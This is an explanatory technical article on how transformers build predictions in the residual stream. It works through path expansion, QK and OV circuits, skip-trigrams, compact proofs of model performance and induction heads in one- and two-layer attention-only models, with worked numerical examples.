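# The residual-stream decomposition of transformers and the privileged-basis question

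## How a transformer builds its prediction in the residual stream

A transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token position, and in the usual design every layer changes that vector only by adding another vector to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because the total is a sum, they can separate it into its terms and examine what each part of the network contributed to the final prediction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published by the AI company Anthropic, used this decomposition as the basis of a method for reading the weights of small trained models. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse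 engineer the computations inside a trained network.

The additive design of the residual stream gives no special role to any individual coordinate of the vector at each position. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same predictions. Coordinates that the architecture or the training process does treat specially form a privileged basis. Determining whether a trained model's residual stream has one requires measurement as well as theory.

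### From token to prediction

The transformers discussed here are decoder-only models, which process text from left to right and, at every position, assign a probability to each possible next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "Thanks for all the", which a good language model should continue with "fish".

The model first looks up each token's column in the embedding matrix W_E, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The column for "the" becomes the starting vector at the fourth position. This lookup is linear because it is equivalent to multiplying W_E by a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 at the token's index. Many models then add a second vector that encodes the position. The models of Elhage and colleagues instead use positional information only when the attention layers compute queries and keys, so the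 starting vector contains none.

A stack of blocks follows, with 12 in the smallest version of GPT-3 and 96 in the largest. Each block contains an attention layer and then an MLP layer (often called a "feedforward layer" in textbooks).

Only the attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. In each head, three matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. These are shorter than the full vector, with 64 numbers each instead of 512 in the original 2017 transformer. To update the position of "the", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key. A softmax exponentiates these scores and rescales them into weights that sum to one. Later positions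 get a weight of zero, because otherwise the model could look ahead at the token it is supposed to predict. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to the length of the full vector. The weights form the attention pattern A, a grid with one row per receiving position and one column per source position.

The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate vector is usually about four times as wide as the stream, and its coordinates after the nonlinear function are the layer's neurons.

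After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at each position into logits, one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Many models save parameters by using the transpose of W_E as W_U. Most current transformers normalise the vector, roughly by rescaling it to a standard size, each time a layer takes it as input and again before the unembedding.

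### The stream as a running sum

Written as an equation, the vector at one position after the last block is

final stream = embedding + (sum of all head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs).

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used heavily in interpretability research, has 12 blocks, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, 2024). Ignoring biases, its final residual stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Because the unembedding W_U is linear, applying it to this sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) point out in their course notes, *Formulation*, that each component therefore has its own vector of logits, apart from normalisation, and that these vectors add up to the model's logits. The logit lens technique applies W_U to the stream partway through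 the blocks to show which tokens the partial sum already favours.

This sum only partly separates the components' contributions. A head in the eighth block computes its output from a stream that already contains the outputs of seven blocks, so its term mixes their influences together. Path expansion separates these influences by substituting each component's input into its formula until only tokens remain.

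The residual stream does no processing of its own, and components read from it and write to it through linear maps. A component reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix such as W_V, and writes by multiplying a result by a matrix such as W_O and adding the product to the stream. If an early component writes with a matrix W_out and a later one reads with W_in, the product W_in W_out gives the strength of the connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights.

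A head with 64-dimensional value vectors can read from at most 64 independent directions of the stream and write to at most 64, so heads in a wide model can easily use separate subspaces without interfering with one another. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until another component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such removal in a few neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, as one would expect of neurons that clear information from the stream.

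Such tidying is useful because the stream is crowded. If each MLP layer has four neurons per stream dimension, a 50-layer model has 100 neurons per stream dimension before its halfway point and another 100 after it. On his blog, Made of Bugs, Elhage compares the stream to an "opaque data structure" that holds many features nobody can access directly. This is why the 2021 paper multiplies out the weights on either side of the stream and includes little analysis of the stream's own values.

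Not all recent transformers use a plain sum of layer outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two large Chinese models that keep several parallel streams for each position. Each layer takes a weighted combination of the streams as its input. The model then mixes the streams through a small matrix and adds the layer's output to each stream with a separate weight. Another design, Attention Residuals, replaces the equal-weight sum of earlier outputs with a weighted sum whose weights are computed for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using a version that groups layers into blocks of eight. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to several, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026). With the mixing weights fixed at their values for a given input, the state in both designs is still a linear combination of the embedding and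 the layers' outputs, but the coefficients are no longer all equal to one.

### Why heads can be treated one at a time

Textbooks and program code present an attention layer as a single unit. The layer stacks the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix, which seems to blend the heads together. It does not. In the original transformer, eight heads produce 64 numbers each, and stacking gives a vector of 512. The output matrix has 512 columns. Its first 64 columns only ever multiply numbers from the first head, the next 64 only numbers from the second, and so on. Cutting the matrix into eight blocks at those boundaries gives

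[W_O^1 W_O^2 … W_O^8] · (r^1 stacked on r^2 … stacked on r^8) = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + … + W_O^8 r^8,

where r^1 is the first head's weighted average of values and W_O^1 is the first block. The two sides are equal for any weights whatever. Programmers prefer the left-hand side because one large multiplication runs faster on current hardware. For analysis the right-hand side is better: each head has an output matrix of its own and adds its own vector to the stream, without reference to the other heads in its layer.

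### Notation

The notation below follows Elhage and colleagues, who treat the vector at each position as a column and write matrices to its left. Jurafsky and Martin treat it as a row and write matrices to its right, so their formulas look different but are equivalent.

| Symbol | Size | Role |
|---|---|---|
| x_i | d_model | residual stream at position i |
| W_E | d_model × n_vocab | turns a token into its starting vector |
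| W_U | n_vocab × d_model | turns the final stream into logits |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d_model | produce a head's queries, keys and values |
| W_O | d_model × d_head | maps a head's result back to the stream |
| A | n_context × n_context | attention pattern; A_ij is the weight position i gives to position j |

Here d_model is the width of the stream, d_head is the width of a query, key or value, n_vocab is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and n_context is the number of positions.

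With these symbols, the output of a head at position i is W_O times the sum over j of A_ij W_V x_j. The numbers A_ij determine how much each position contributes, and the matrices W_V and W_O transform each vector. Because A acts only across positions and the W matrices act only within each vector, mixing positions and transforming vectors can be done in either order. The tensor product A ⊗ W denotes the map that does both, mixing positions according to A and applying W to each vector.

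For example, with two positions, the first can attend only to itself, so the first row of A is (1, 0). Let the second row be (0.3, 0.7). Then A ⊗ W sends the pair of vectors (x_1, x_2) to the pair (W x_1, W(0.3 x_1 + 0.7 x_2)). As a matrix, A ⊗ W is a grid of blocks, where the block at row i and column j is A_ij times W. Loftus and colleagues write it in this form.

Products of such maps are simple, because the position parts multiply with each other and so do the vector parts. A head first applies W_V to every vector, then mixes positions, then applies W_O to every vector. If Id is the identity, which leaves its side unchanged, the three steps collapse into one:

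(Id ⊗ W_O) · (A ⊗ Id) · (Id ⊗ W_V) = A ⊗ W_O W_V.

The matrices W_O and W_V thus affect the output only through their product, usually written W_OV. Similarly, W_Q and W_K affect the attention scores only through the product W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, because the score between positions i and j, before scaling, is the dot product of W_Q x_i and W_K x_j, which equals x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j. These products are more useful for interpreting the weights than the separate matrices are. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M^{-1} leaves the head's behaviour unchanged, so a single entry of W_V means little on its own.

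A head is not linear in the stream because its attention pattern A is computed from the stream through a softmax. If we record A on a given input and hold it fixed (frozen attention), the rest of the head is linear.

### What "white box" means here

In one sense a transformer is a white box as soon as someone has its weights. Every number is open to inspection, and anyone can trace each multiplication that led to "fish". In that sense a compiled computer program is a white box too, and few people can read one. Elhage and colleagues draw this comparison themselves: they liken their aim to that of a programmer who turns a complicated binary back into source code. The stronger sense of "white box" is the one that matters for the residual-stream decomposition, and it asks whether the visible weights can be rewritten in a form that a person can read. (The name "white-box transformer" also belongs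 to an unrelated architecture, CRATE, whose layers *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) derives from an explicit optimisation objective.)

The rewritten model is algebraically identical to the original, and running both versions on the same text can confirm this to within rounding error. But this doesn't show that the rewritten model's terms are interpretable, meaning that a person can look at a term and say what it does. A table listing the model's output for every possible input would also be exact, but it wouldn't help a person understand how the model works.

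For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix describing how attended tokens affect predicted tokens through a single head has roughly 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues (2021) say they understand a one-layer model the way one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. They say the algorithm is no longer a mystery, but the model contains far too much to hold in one's head.

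### What the 2021 paper left out

To get an exact sum with manageable terms, Elhage and colleagues studied models of at most two layers and left out MLP layers, biases and normalisation. They call leaving out the MLP layers a "very substantive" change, but describe ignoring biases and normalisation as "more superficial" and done mainly to keep the equations clean.

The paper's equations can omit biases, the constant vectors that many layers add to their results, without losing generality. One can give the stream an extra coordinate that always equals 1 and store each bias as the weights attached to that coordinate, which turns a model with biases into an equivalent model without them. It is less clear that the equations can omit normalisation. Most of the operation is a fixed map that one can merge into neighbouring weights, but the rescaling factor changes with the input. The small models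 in the paper do apply layer normalisation every time a layer reads the stream, although the equations leave it out.

The models leave out MLP layers for two reasons. Earlier work of this kind had dealt with vision networks, which had no attention heads, so the researchers wanted to focus on heads, and these can be treated more cleanly on their own. They had also made much less progress on MLP layers than on attention, and they call the omission "a major weakness of our work". MLP layers are harder to analyze because each has a nonlinear function in the middle. Freezing the attention patterns makes an attention-only model linear in its input tokens, but a model with MLP layers would still contain that function, and one cannot multiply through it.

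The paper removed the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer block. If the stream has width d, the four attention matrices hold about 4d² parameters, and the two MLP matrices, with a hidden layer of width 4d, hold about 8d². Elhage and colleagues expect the share they can explain in an ordinary model to be smaller than the remaining third, because many attention heads act through the MLP layers.

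## One attention layer as a sum of paths from token to prediction

The simplest transformer has no layers at all. It looks up the current token's vector and applies the unembedding to it, so its logits are

T = W_U W_E.

This product is a matrix with one row and one column per vocabulary entry. The column for "the" lists a logit for every token that might come next. The product uses only the current token, so the model makes the same prediction after "Thanks for all the" as after "She opened the". It can only learn bigram statistics, which are how often each token directly follows another. At best, each column approximates the logarithms of those frequencies. The fit cannot be perfect because the product passes through a stream of d_model numbers, which limits its rank. In the 12-head models of Elhage and colleagues, d_model is 768, so the matrix has about 50,000 by 50,000 entries but a rank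 of at most 768.

The term W_U W_E reappears in every larger transformer as the direct path, which runs from embedding to unembedding and skips all the layers. Other parts of the model also represent some of the bigram statistics, and the direct path tends to supply the rest. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack", which doesn't follow from any general rule of grammar. The example also shows why W_U should not be the inverse of W_E, despite the name "unembedding", since an inverse would make every token predict itself.

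### Multiplying out the layer

With one attention layer, the model is a product of three factors, which act from right to left:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E).

The superscript h labels the heads. The Id in the middle factor stands for the stream itself, which carries the embedding past the attention layer unchanged, and each A^h ⊗ W_OV^h is what one head adds. Multiplying the middle factor by the embedding on its right gives

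Id ⊗ W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_OV^h W_E).

Multiplying this by the unembedding on its left gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E).

This rewriting, called path expansion, turns a product of layers into a sum of complete paths from input tokens to output logits. A layer with 12 heads has 13 paths, the direct path and one through each head. The derivation uses only the distributive law and the rule for multiplying tensor products, so it holds for any weights.

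Let t_j be the one-hot vector for the token at position j. The logits at position i are then

W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j,

where j runs over the positions up to and including i.

### Two tables per head

In a one-layer model the heads read the embeddings directly, so x_i = W_E t_i. Substituting this into the attention score x_i^T W_QK x_j gives

t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t_j.

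The matrix in brackets is the head's QK circuit. It has a row for every possible current token and a column for every possible earlier token, and the two one-hot vectors select a single entry. Dividing that entry by the square root of d_head gives the earlier token's score.

The head's OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, is a vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrix. The column for a given token lists how much that token would raise or lower each logit if it received all of the head's attention. The current token affects only how much attention the earlier token gets, not the values in its column.

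These tables are very large, but each has a rank of at most 64 because the heads pass information through vectors of 64 numbers. Two thin matrices with about 3.2 million entries each are enough to store one table.

Position affects the queries and keys in these models, so a real attention score has positional parts that the token table lacks. A few heads depend mainly on position, including one that attends either to the current token or to the one before it. Normalisation before the attention layer is easier to account for. It acts on one of a fixed set of embeddings, so Elhage and colleagues could apply it to every embedding in advance.

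### Running the model twice

Like a single head, the expanded formula is linear only when the attention patterns are frozen. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment in which someone runs the model twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern, which depends only on the QK circuits. The second run replaces the newly computed patterns with the recorded ones, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. This reproduces the model's output exactly for the recorded text, but it doesn't show how the patterns would change if the text did.

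A made-up model with three tokens (A, B and C) and one head shows the arithmetic. The text so far is "A B", so B is the current token. Suppose the QK circuit gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0, after scaling. The softmax turns these into weights of e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 1/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.12. Suppose also that the direct path from B contributes logits of (0, −1, 1) for A, B and C, and that the OV circuit's entries are (3, 0, 0) for an attended A and (0, 0, 1) for an attended B. The logits are then a sum of three lists:

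| Contribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from B | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Head, from A: 0.88 × (3, 0, 0) | 2.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Head, from B: 0.12 × (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Total | 2.64 | −1 | 1.12 |

The direct path alone gives C a probability of about 67%. Adding the head makes A the most likely prediction, at about 80%, and we can see exactly which entries caused the change.

### What trained heads contain

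In this example, the head raises the probability of A after B because A appeared earlier. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram and write it as [source] … [destination][out]. The source is an earlier token, the destination is the current token, and the out token is the one whose probability the head changes. They describe a one-layer attention-only model as a bigram model combined with several skip-trigram models, one for each head. To find skip-trigrams in trained models, they searched the two tables for large entries.

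Most heads turned out to use much of their capacity for copying. Their OV circuits raise the probability of whatever token they attend to, and their QK circuits favour earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. Some of this copying depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokeniser may have a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". Other skip-trigrams reflect facts about the world. When "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", one head raises the probability of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament.

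The researchers also used eigenvalues to measure copying in each head, because picking out striking entries by eye doesn't show how common it is. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if M v = λv, meaning that M only rescales it, and λ is its eigenvalue. For an OV circuit, v is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. The trained heads' eigenvalues were heavily skewed towards positive values, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads were copying to a significant degree. Inspecting the tables by hand led to the same conclusion. The calculation takes little compute because the products PQ and QP have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a 64-by-64 matrix can replace the 50,000-by-50,000 one.

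The test can still mislead. Take a two-token vocabulary and the OV matrix

[ −1 3 ]
[ −2 4 ].

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1, as the first column shows. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries (here, 3), so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that attending to a token raises its own logit on average, not for every token. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and treat the test as strong evidence of copying, not proof. They also doubt that copying has one correct definition. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is a kind of copying even though no single token is repeated.

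The test is harder to interpret in a more recent example. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models to read a sequence such as "John Mary Mary" and a marker token, then produce the name that occurred only once. A one-layer model with one head split its prediction about evenly between the two names. With two heads it was always right, although it had been trained on all 60 possible sequences. Adhikari summarises each OV circuit by dividing the sum of its eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 when all are positive. One head scored 1, and its output pointed mostly along the sum of the two names' directions. The other scored 0.55, and its output pointed mostly along the correct name minus the wrong one. Adding the two outputs cancels much of the wrong name. This could not have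 been inferred from the score of 0.55 alone, because half of that head's eigenvalues were positive and the rest were complex numbers with negative real parts.

### Why "keep … in mind" brings "keep … in bay"

The tables also explain a class of mistakes that follow from the form of a head's contribution. Elhage and colleagues observed that when one head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They found such errors often.

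Let a be the source token, b the current token and c the possible next token. With the rest of the text fixed, a head's effect on the logit of c has the factored form

f(a, b, c) = f1(a, b) f2(a, c),

where f1 is the attention weight that b gives to a, and f2 is the OV entry from a to c. No factor contains both b and c. Once the head attends to "keep", it adds the same list of logit changes whether the current token is "in" or "at", and only the size of the change can differ. If "keep" gets a weight of 0.5 from both words, and its OV entries are 4 for "mind" and 4 for "bay", all four phrases gain 2.

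Changing the numbers doesn't help, because the factored form implies

f(keep, in, mind) · f(keep, at, bay) = f(keep, in, bay) · f(keep, at, mind).

Both sides contain the same four factors in a different order. Attention weights are never negative, so if both effects on the left are positive, the attention weights and the OV entries for "mind" and "bay" must all be positive. The effects on the right are then positive too, so the two wrong phrases also gain.

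Other paths can reduce these errors. The direct path could make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" had appeared. One head could handle "in mind" and a second "at bay", but the second head might have been more useful elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues think accepting the errors is probably a good trade-off for the model overall, though they did not measure how much the errors reduce prediction accuracy.

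### What separate skip-trigrams miss

A head's skip-trigrams affect one another's contributions, because the softmax makes the attention weights sum to one. A list of skip-trigrams doesn't show this dependence. Suppose the earlier example also had a C before the current token, with an attention score of 4. The weight on A would fall from 0.88 to about 0.12, and A's contribution from 2.64 to about 0.35. The top prediction would switch from A back to C, even though C's entries in the OV circuit are all zero.

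This competition lets a one-layer model compute things that no sum of independent skip-trigrams can. For example, suppose a model must label short reviews with "+" or "−" after a colon. "Very good:" and "not bad:" should get "+", while "very bad:" and "not good:" should get "−". The current token is always the colon, so in a sum of independent skip-trigrams each earlier word makes a fixed contribution to the "+" logit minus the "−" logit. If these contributions are v, n, g and b for "very", "not", "good" and "bad", the positive reviews require v + g > 0 and n + b > 0, so v + n + g + b > 0. The negative reviews require v + b < 0 and n + g < 0, so v + n + g + b < 0, which contradicts the first result.

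Two attention heads can do it. When "not" is present, the first head gives it nearly all its attention, and because the head's OV entries for "not" are zero, the head adds almost nothing to the prediction. When "not" is absent, this head attends to "good" or "bad" and promotes the matching sign. The second head does the same with "very" in place of "not", but promotes the opposite sign. Elhage and colleagues note in passing that the attention pattern depends on all the source tokens. This limits what one can learn from the tables, because an entry gives a token's attention score, but the token's weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens.

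### Exact is not the same as understandable

Every entry in the path sum's tables refers to actual tokens, but there are far too many entries to read. A model with 12 heads and a 50,000-token vocabulary expands into 25 tables: one for the direct path and two for each head. At 2.5 billion entries each, the tables hold about 62 billion numbers, while the original model has about 79 million weights if the embedding and unembedding are separate. The expanded model is easier to relate to tokens but almost 800 times larger, which is why it is compared to a giant linear regression.

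Even a single entry can be hard to interpret. Heads can substitute for one another, so an entry near zero may mean only that another head already handles that pair of tokens. Scores in the QK circuit also can't be compared directly across current tokens. Adding the same number to every score in one row leaves the softmax unchanged, so a score of 5 in the row for "in" may correspond to less attention than a score of 2 in the row for "at".

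A small example shows how far correct entries can be from readable facts. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, constructs a one-head layer that answers where three people were born and where they live. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. The head always divides its attention equally between the person and the question, and its OV circuit has these entries:

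| Attended token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born_in | 0 | 2 |
| lives_in | 2 | 0 |

For "Colin born_in", the average of the two rows is (2, 1), so the answer is Malaysia. The layer answers all six questions correctly, including both about Astrid, whose row is blank. The row for "born_in" favours Singapore, although Colin was born in Malaysia. The layer therefore encodes the facts only in the sums of the rows. Wong adds that when a layer has more capacity than the facts require, infinitely many circuits can encode them.

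Making a model tiny doesn't solve the problem either. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they still cannot fully explain one with 432 parameters, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. These two models are recurrent networks, an older design without attention, so the result doesn't bear directly on path expansion. ARC's standard is also demanding, because an explanation must let researchers estimate the model's accuracy from its structure, without sampling its answers.

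### From readings to guarantees

A person can read a table and still be wrong about what the model does. One way to check the interpretation is to use it in a proof about the model's performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for one-layer, one-head attention-only models that receive four numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. They trained 151 such models, whose accuracy averaged 99.92%.

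Path expansion splits each model into a QK circuit, an OV circuit and a direct path. The QK circuit gives larger numbers more attention, largely regardless of the current token. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The OV circuit copies the attended number to the output, and the direct path contributes almost nothing. Position hardly matters either, since deleting its effect on the attention scores left accuracy essentially unchanged.

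A proof here is a calculation on the weights that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy over all possible inputs. The most direct proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (almost 17 million) inputs and counts the correct answers. Understanding how the model works should allow a shorter proof. A proof must assume the worst possible values for any part of the model it does not compute exactly, so a wrong or incomplete explanation lowers the certified accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for grading an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

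| Proof | Approximate operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the three paths and check each exhaustively | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every three-token combination | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also reduce the QK circuit to its main direction | 2²² | 67.5% |

The proof in the second row considers only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues show that, because attention takes a weighted average, a model that is right on all the simplified versions of a sequence is also right on the sequence itself. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

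Most of that saving comes from the exact split into paths, and relatively little from a human description of what the paths do. The more compact proofs rely more on the description, including the claim that the QK circuit mostly measures a number's size. They save a further factor of 8 to 16 but certify an accuracy of only about 70%. The description is nearly accurate, since the QK circuit's main component is about 620 times larger than the next one, but the proof has to count the nonzero remainder as always harmful. Among proofs of the same length, those for models whose QK circuit was closer to a single component certified higher accuracy, as expected if the bound measures how faithful the explanation is.

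The method had two problems even in this setting. The researchers could not find a much shorter way to verify the OV circuit's copying than multiplying out its matrices. Small errors also compounded when they approximated each matrix in the QK circuit separately. The worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee.

Each new model and task needed its own handwritten proof, so later researchers have tried to reduce the manual work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool trained to describe a model's activations at several layers with a shared set of features. The resulting bounds are informative for individual MLP layers but not for a whole model. Other researchers use neural network verification software to find circuits that provably agree with the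 model over a continuous region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both this approach and that of Gross and colleagues still work only on small models, because the proof techniques are hard to scale.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, obtained guarantees at the scale of GPT-2 small by first changing the model. He trained a variant with components that are easier to verify, removed its normalisation, replaced selected attention heads with short symbolic programs and retrained only the parameters attached to those programs. The resulting circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and solver software verified its choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. The guarantee applies only to this rebuilt model and these prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the set. The same compression failed on a nearly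 identical task, choosing the right closing bracket, where the extracted circuit was exactly right only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

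## Two attention layers: heads that build on other heads

A second attention layer can use what the first one wrote to the stream. As a product, the model now has four factors:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h2 A^h2 ⊗ W_OV^h2) · (Id + Σ_h1 A^h1 ⊗ W_OV^h1) · (Id ⊗ W_E).

Here h1 labels the heads in the first layer and h2 those in the second. Multiplying out gives three groups of terms:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E

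 + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

 + Σ_h2 Σ_h1 (A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E).

The first line is the direct path. The second has one term for every head in either layer, in the same form as in a one-layer model. The third has one term for every pair of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. Elhage and colleagues call each pair a virtual attention head. With 12 heads per layer, the sum has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms.

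A virtual head has its own matrix, W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1, and its own attention pattern, A^h2 A^h1. The pattern's entry for positions i and j is Σ_k A^h2_ik A^h1_kj, which sums over every two-step path from i to j. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw ordinary heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, possibly because virtual heads already provide any useful information from that token.

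### Composition through queries, keys and values

A second-layer head reads the stream through W_Q, W_K and W_V, and any of these can read what a first-layer head wrote. In Q-composition, the earlier head has written to the current position, which changes the later head's query. In K-composition, it has written to a source position, which changes how well that position matches a query. In V-composition, the later head moves the earlier head's output to a new position.

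Only V-composition adds terms to the logit sum. With the attention patterns frozen, a second-layer head's output is W_OV^h2 times a weighted average of stream vectors. Those vectors include the first layer's outputs, which pass through W_OV^h2 and produce the third line of the expansion. Queries and keys affect only the frozen pattern A^h2, so Q- and K-composition can change only the size of existing terms.

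This makes the logit sum easy to misread. A second-layer head may attend to the right token only because a first-layer head marked it, yet the result appears in the sum as a single-head term that doesn't include the first-layer head. Identifying that head requires expanding the attention scores too.

### Expanding a second-layer attention score

After the first layer, the stream at position i is

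x_i = W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_ik W_OV^h W_E t_k.

Leaving out position and scaling, a second-layer head's score between positions i and j is x_i^T W_QK x_j. Both vectors are now sums, so the score splits into four groups of terms:

t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t_j

 + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_ik t_k^T (W_E^T W_OV^hT W_QK W_E) t_j

 + Σ_h Σ_l A^h_jl t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_OV^h W_E) t_l

 + Σ_g Σ_h Σ_k Σ_l A^g_ik A^h_jl t_k^T (W_E^T W_OV^gT W_QK W_OV^h W_E) t_l.

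Every bracket is a vocabulary-by-vocabulary table, as in the one-layer QK circuit. The first line compares the two tokens themselves. In the second line, a first-layer head has brought an earlier token t_k to the query side, which the table compares with t_j. The third line does the same on the key side, comparing the current token with a token t_l at or before the source position.

| Query comes from | Key comes from | Terms with 12 heads | Composition |
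|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Embedding | 1 | None |
| First-layer head | Embedding | 12 | Q |
| Embedding | First-layer head | 12 | K |
| First-layer head | First-layer head | 144 | Q and K |

Each second-layer head thus has 169 terms in its attention score alone. Elhage and colleagues write each term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W, where A_q and A_k describe how information moved on the query and key sides, and W is the matrix that compares the two.

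### Building an induction head

In small two-layer models, composition mostly builds induction heads, which continue repeated text. Suppose the tokeniser splits " Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". If a passage mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs Durs", an induction head should promote "ley" as the next token.

The preparation happens in the first layer, where a previous-token head at the first "ley" attends one position back and adds W_OV^h1 W_E t_urs to the stream. The vector at "ley" now also carries information about the token before it.

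When the text reaches the second "urs", the induction head forms a query from that token. The K-composition term compares this query with the previous-token information at every earlier position, using the table W_E^T W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E. If the table has large diagonal entries, which pair each token with itself, the highest score goes to the position after the first "urs", which holds "ley". The head's OV circuit then copies "ley" by raising its logit.

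For example, suppose "ley" gets an attention score of 6 and nine other positions get 0. The weight on "ley" is e⁶/(e⁶ + 9) ≈ 0.98, and if the OV entry from "ley" to itself is 5, its logit rises by about 4.9. This increase appears in the logit sum as an ordinary single-head term, even though the 0.98 weight depends on the previous-token head.

An induction head follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] for any tokens A and B. A copying head in a one-layer model must have learned in training that "ley" plausibly follows "urs", whereas an induction head can use an earlier occurrence of the pair in the context. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) constructs an induction head by hand from two heads, which shows that the mechanism is sufficient, but warns that trained versions are likely to be messier.

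One-layer models cannot do this because a position's key depends only on its own token and position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation with an architecture that replaces each key with a learned mixture of that position's key and the previous position's. This gives a one-layer model the information that K-composition would otherwise supply. Unlike ordinary one-layer models, the modified ones became much better at using earlier text.

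*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes another way to build an induction head, using Q-composition. At the second "urs", a first-layer head attends to the first "urs" and copies that token's position into the residual stream. The second-layer head uses this position in its query to attend to the token just after the first "urs". This method does not work, at least in its simple form, in the models Elhage and colleagues studied, whose heads use positions to compute attention but cannot copy them. The tutorial *Induction heads* notes that a model might compute positions by other means, but its author knew of no model that had formed an induction head that way.

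### Testing the account

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Because the tokens were random, knowing which words usually go together didn't help predict the next one. The proposed induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

The researchers also examined the weights. If the account is right, the K-composition table should match tokens with themselves and the OV circuit should copy them, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the maximum for eigenvalue positivity on both. The researchers had first selected these heads for their strong K-composition, but strong composition could equally have had negative eigenvalues, so the sign is separate evidence.

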